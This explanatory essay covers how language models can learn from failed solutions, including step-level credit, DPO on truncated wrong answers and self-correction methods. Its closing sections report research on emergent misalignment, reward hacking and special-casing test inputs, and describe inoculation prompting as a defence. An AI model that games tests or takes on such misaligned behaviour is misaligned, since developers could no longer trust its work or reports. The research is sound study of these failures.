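In the invented example below, the model solves the problem half the time from scratch, and the software samples 20 completions after each step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the step | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Advantage | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

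Step seven takes the success rate from 0.75 to zero, so the penalty belongs there. Steps eight to ten have an advantage of zero because the attempt was already lost. The advantages add up to −0.50, which is the final result (0) minus the success rate at the start (0.50). A method that uses only the final answer has the same total to assign but no information about how to divide it among the steps.

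The estimates require many completions and are still noisy. The table uses 220 completions, including 20 from the start, to diagnose one failed attempt. With 20 completions, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the small rises before step seven could be chance, but the fall at step seven is too large to be.

Sampling finds the step after which this model fails, which may not be the first false statement. If the model usually corrects an arithmetic error in later steps, the error barely changes the success rate. A true but unhelpful step can lower the rate sharply if it leads the model into a dead end.

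### The eightfold gain in data efficiency

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of sampling to measure how much wrong solutions help when added to right ones. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. Fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on more of this data reduced their errors slowly. The error rate was roughly proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

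The researchers then had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept up to four different correct ones. Training the original model on these worked as well as training it on twice as many problems with the stronger models' solutions. Even one self-written solution per problem worked better than one from a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues found that the self-written solutions were more probable under the original model, and suggest that the model therefore had less need to memorise them.

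Training on more self-written solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Some solutions contained spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent a correct answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, and her relatives give her another $45. The model calculated that she needed 100 × 2 = $200, then ignored that figure and correctly found that she was $5 short. The answer passed the check, so training reinforced the doubling too. When the researchers deliberately inserted steps like this into the training solutions, the resulting model did worse than the one that had written the solutions.

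One method samples eight wrong solutions per problem, estimates the success rate after each step, and cuts each solution off at the first step with the lowest rate. The shortened solution is the rejected response in DPO, and a complete correct solution is the chosen one. Training on these pairs matched fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. DPO with whole wrong solutions as rejected responses was no better than fine-tuning alone. On MATH, the step-level method improved further when the rejected responses also included correct solutions cut off at a spurious step.

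An eightfold gain in data efficiency is equivalent to having eight times the data, which on the fitted curves removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method reduces the number of problems needed, but not the computation. Setlur and colleagues scored each step by whether at least one of five completions succeeded, so scoring eight wrong solutions of ten steps each would take at least 400 completions.

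The best-of-five score also emphasises mistakes that the model usually can't recover from, even in five tries. If single completions succeed 75% of the time before a step and 25% after it, the best-of-five rate falls only from 99.9% to 76%. If they succeed 5% of the time after it, the rate falls to 23%.

### Why penalising one step might generalise better

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. The two responses in a pair must share the same opening and differ in the next step. The rejected step is an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned model, and the chosen step is drawn with a probability that rises with its advantage over the rejected one. The best policy under the DPO loss is then the one that maximises

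average over the model's solutions of Σ log π(step | problem, earlier steps) · e^(A/β)

This is supervised fine-tuning with a different weight on each step. With β = 0.25, step five in the table gets a weight of e^0.4, or about 1.5, and step seven gets e^−3, or about 0.05. No weight is negative, so the model still learns to imitate step seven, but so weakly that the step's probability shifts to better continuations.

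Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so a model can have a low average loss and still get wrong the one step that decides the answer. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a graph puzzle in which several paths leave a central point and the model must trace the one that ends at a given place. Only the first move is difficult, since the model can copy the rest of the path from the graph's description. The fine-tuned model memorised the first moves in the training set and didn't generalise to new graphs, while step-level training greatly reduced the test error.

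Step-level training worked only if it began early enough. It gave no improvement when it started from a checkpoint that had already memorised the training graphs, because the model's completions succeeded and so no step looked bad. The estimates can also reward a spurious step if the model nearly always writes it and still reaches the right answer. Developers should therefore collect failed attempts before the model overfits to the problems.

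The proof matches the experiments only loosely. When two responses share an opening, its probability cancels out of the DPO margin, so the correct steps in it aren't penalised. But in the practical version Setlur and colleagues describe, the chosen response is a separate complete solution, and the rejected one includes everything up to and including the mistake. In the ten-step example, this avoids penalising steps eight to ten but still penalises steps one to six. The eightfold figure is therefore more direct evidence for cutting wrong solutions short than for exact weighting by advantage.

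### What later work changed

Reinforcement learning on final answers is less crude than the ten-step example suggests. If the policy samples new attempts throughout training, a sound opening also appears in successful attempts, which raise its probability again. Averaged over enough attempts, the update to each step is proportional to that step's advantage, even though each attempt gets only one score. Step-level estimates then mainly reduce noise. This helps explain why penalising whole wrong attempts improved a model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, while DPO on a fixed set of whole solutions gained nothing in Setlur and colleagues' experiments.

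The noise can still do harm. Deng, Ren and colleagues found that a single GRPO update often made correct attempts less likely when the wrong ones were nearly right. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) sampled completions from intermediate steps during reinforcement learning, replacing the separate network that PPO normally trains to predict success. They reported higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH in less training time. So later work supports step-level credit as a refinement, though penalties can work without it.

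The finding about self-written solutions has also held up, though later work suggests that variety among the solutions matters. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a model solve each problem with different strategies, such as working backwards or breaking the problem into parts. They fine-tuned one copy on 16 correct solutions to each of 463 problems and another on a single correct solution to each of 7,408 problems, so both were trained on the same number of examples. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on varied solutions scored about 7% higher in relative terms. Setlur and colleagues' extra solutions may have stopped helping partly because they were too alike.

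### Training on a correction

A failed attempt can also serve as context for a better answer. Methods that use it this way differ in what the prompt contains and which tokens the loss covers. If the prompt contains the wrong answer to the odd-primes problem and the loss covers only the correction, the model learns to repair the list. Including the wrong answer in the loss as well also teaches the model the error of leaving out 29.

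Chain of Hindsight, which Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel introduced in 2023, puts a bad and a good response in one training text, each with a label in words. The loss covers both responses but not the labels, so the model learns to write the bad response too, but only after a label that marks it as bad. After training, users prompt the model for a good response. The researchers reported that human judges preferred its summaries and dialogue to those from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning with a reward model.

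In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) put the problem and a wrong solution in the prompt, so the model isn't trained to produce the mistake. The target is a correction by GPT-4 that identifies the faulty step, explains it and finishes the problem. In the odd-primes case, the target might be an explanation that the final set omits 29, followed by the answer, 9. Adding such corrections to ordinary worked solutions raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on GSM8K by about two points. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, so the gain shows the value of its corrections, not of mistakes alone.

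SCoRe, from Kumar and colleagues (2024), trains a model to correct itself without outside help. The model answers, is told to look for mistakes but not whether there are any, and answers again. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections had worked poorly, either because the mistakes in the examples no longer matched the ones the model made or because the model learned to repeat its first answer almost unchanged. SCoRe therefore uses reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. On MATH, a Gemini model's second answers were about 11 percentage points less accurate than its first before training and about 4 points more accurate afterwards.

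### Learning from a stronger model's failures

In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 69,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the ones they trained. Early in training, the prompt for some of the eight attempts in each GRPO group includes a wrong solution and an instruction to find its errors and solve the problem correctly. The prompt for the other attempts contains only the problem. The model is trained only on its own new attempts, not on the failed solution. The share of attempts with a failed solution in the prompt falls to zero, so by the end the model practises with only the problem, as it will in use.

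Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 37.0% after GRPO alone. Over half of this gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1% to 37.5%. The score on MATH-500 didn't change. The average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, mostly through ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model already scored higher on ARC-Challenge, so the training may have brought out existing knowledge more than it taught new reasoning.

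How much a failed solution helped depended heavily on which model wrote it. With one of DeepSeek-R1's failures in the prompt, the policy solved many more problems than it did unaided. The policy's own failures helped only a little, and a weaker model's failures made it perform worse. According to a model that scores individual steps, DeepSeek-R1's failures stayed correct for longer before going wrong. Removing either the correct opening or the part with the error reduced the benefit.

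Much of the gain may therefore come from a strong model's partial solution, which GRPO alone didn't include. This would resemble POPE, where the prompt contains the opening of a reference solution. But having something to repair also seems to matter, since putting complete correct solutions in the prompt gave an early improvement and then made training collapse. Bi and colleagues also used an answer matcher to identify failures, so some of the attempts it marked wrong may have been correct.

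### Exploring with memory, then training without it

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEAF, a method that lets a model use its own failed attempts. Much of the computation spent on independent attempts is wasted. On MATH-500, 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. LEAF's prompt contains the model's previous attempt (or the last 2,000 tokens of a long one), the verifier's verdict and, for programs, details of the failed tests. The model writes a new attempt, which replaces the old one in the prompt. After every five attempts it starts from scratch, in case it has been refining a hopeless approach.

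This stage changes only the prompt, not the model's weights. Using LEAF with 24 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of the problems across four benchmarks and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solved 84.5%, compared with 77.4% and 78.2% using independent sampling. LEAF matched independent sampling's final success rate with about a quarter of the attempts.

The second stage is self-distillation, in which only the teacher receives an earlier attempt and its feedback. Chen and colleagues use only earlier attempts after which the model gave a correct answer. The loss covers only the student's new output, so neither the earlier attempt nor the correct answer that followed it becomes a training target.

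| Average accuracy on unseen problems | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers found | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| GRPO | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| LEAF | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the fine-tuning comparison, each model rewrote its correct answers to remove any mention of the earlier attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 then fell by more than seven points for both models. The rewritten answers were the model's own text, as in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the model had written them in a context that the student never saw. The same mismatch can make rationalised explanations hard to learn from.

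The comparison does not show how much the failed attempts contributed to the teacher's guidance. Using feedback from another attempt instead lowered the teacher's average accuracy only from 85.7% to 79.3% for Qwen3, and from 78.4% to 76.6% for Olmo. After training, responses were 60% longer on average, and longer responses were associated with larger gains across all the methods. Qwen3 also ran with thinking turned off, so training may have restored some of the longer reasoning it could already do, as in the earlier self-distillation experiments.

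### When the model imitates the mistake

Supervised fine-tuning on text that contains a mistake followed by its correction still makes the mistake more likely. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, ran into this problem while training a model to answer questions about sound recordings. One language model wrote plausible but wrong reasoning for each question, and another continued it with a phrase such as "Let me listen again" and a correction. Fine-tuning on the whole text hindered the trained model's reasoning in general, apparently because that model couldn't distinguish the wrong opening from valid reasoning.

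Kim and colleagues therefore kept these texts for DPO. In one kind of pair, the chosen response is the wrong reasoning followed by its correction, and the rejected response is the same reasoning without the correction. The shared opening cancels out of the margin, as in Setlur and colleagues' proof, so training favours the correction without teaching the mistake. With supervised fine-tuning, a developer can get a similar result by leaving the wrong opening out of the loss.

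RRV and colleagues tested whether wrong solutions can still teach a model something useful, such as the form of a good strategy. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K solutions that followed particular strategies, then trained it with GRPO. With correct solutions using 16 strategies, average pass@64 on six harder benchmarks was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% for GRPO alone. When the solutions followed the strategies but ended in wrong answers, the model scored lower than GRPO alone on all six benchmarks, and adding more strategies didn't help.

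Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one calculation by rule, such as replacing multiplication with division, and carried the error through to the end. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on data with 361 combinations of kinds and amounts of corruption, then trained each resulting model with GRPO. The table shows pass@2 on GSM8K.

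| Fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that were all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight short sums with wrong results | – | 69.3% |

The worst single kind of corruption lowered the score by only 1.8 points after GRPO. Eight nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, made a better starting point than thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of an answer from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning.

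Form is unusually important in their test because the grader accepted an answer only after a fixed marker, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote poorly formatted solutions. The Llama model in RRV and colleagues' experiment had already learned to follow instructions, so examples of form could help it less and wrong reasoning could harm it more. The baselines also differ. Misra and colleagues mainly compared corrupted data with correct data, while RRV and colleagues compared wrong solutions with no fine-tuning.

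Misra and colleagues also tested on the same kind of school problem they trained on, whereas RRV and colleagues fine-tuned on school problems and tested on competition mathematics. Recovery on the training task may not carry over to harder problems. The spurious step in the wallet problem also shows that a correct final answer doesn't mean the faulty steps have gone. The study used a single small model and one dataset, so it is weak support for putting wrong solutions into fine-tuning data and relying on reinforcement learning to remove the resulting errors.

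### Incorrect advice and broad misalignment

Reinforcement learning can correct only what its reward measures, and fine-tuning on wrong outputs can also change behaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.

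Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice in several fields and linked it to patterns of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

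One interpretation is that the model learns to imitate the kind of speaker who would give such advice, and who would behave badly elsewhere too. The training responses were wrong in ways that could hurt the user, so these experiments don't show that arithmetic mistakes in a mathematics dataset would have the same effect. They do suggest that fine-tuning on rejected responses from a harmlessness dataset is risky if the responses aren't labelled as rejected, even in small projects with a narrow aim.

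When Betley, Tan and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, training on the same code didn't cause broad misalignment.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) turned this observation into a method in 2025, in separate papers whose titles both begin with *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes on the response as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model is used. For example, if the data contain programs that pass tests by special-casing the test inputs, the training prompt would tell the model to write code that works only on those inputs.

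Inoculation probably works because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the first token of a special-cased solution has a probability of 0.05 under the ordinary prompt and 0.80 with the instruction. The upward push on its logit is one minus that probability, so it is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.20 with it. Whatever the model does learn is also tied to a prompt that users won't normally write. Inoculation adds the instruction to keep the behaviour from carrying over to ordinary use, which is the opposite of STaR's purpose in removing a hint from the prompt.

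Tan, Woodruff and colleagues ran a simple test in which every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added a training instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. Adding this kind of instruction also reduced emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied the method to special-cased code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in the training data. It reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skill. Instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without training a model on each one.

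MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related idea in reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

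Inoculation has other limits. It cannot protect against a fault the developer hasn't noticed, because the developer has to describe what is wrong with the data. The model also keeps the ability to behave badly, and a user's prompt that resembles the training instruction may bring it out, so testing should cover such prompts as well as ordinary ones. If a filter can identify the bad responses and they contain nothing else worth learning, removing them is simpler. Inoculation is more useful when the same response contains both the fault and the skill, as with a well-written program that special-cases its tests.
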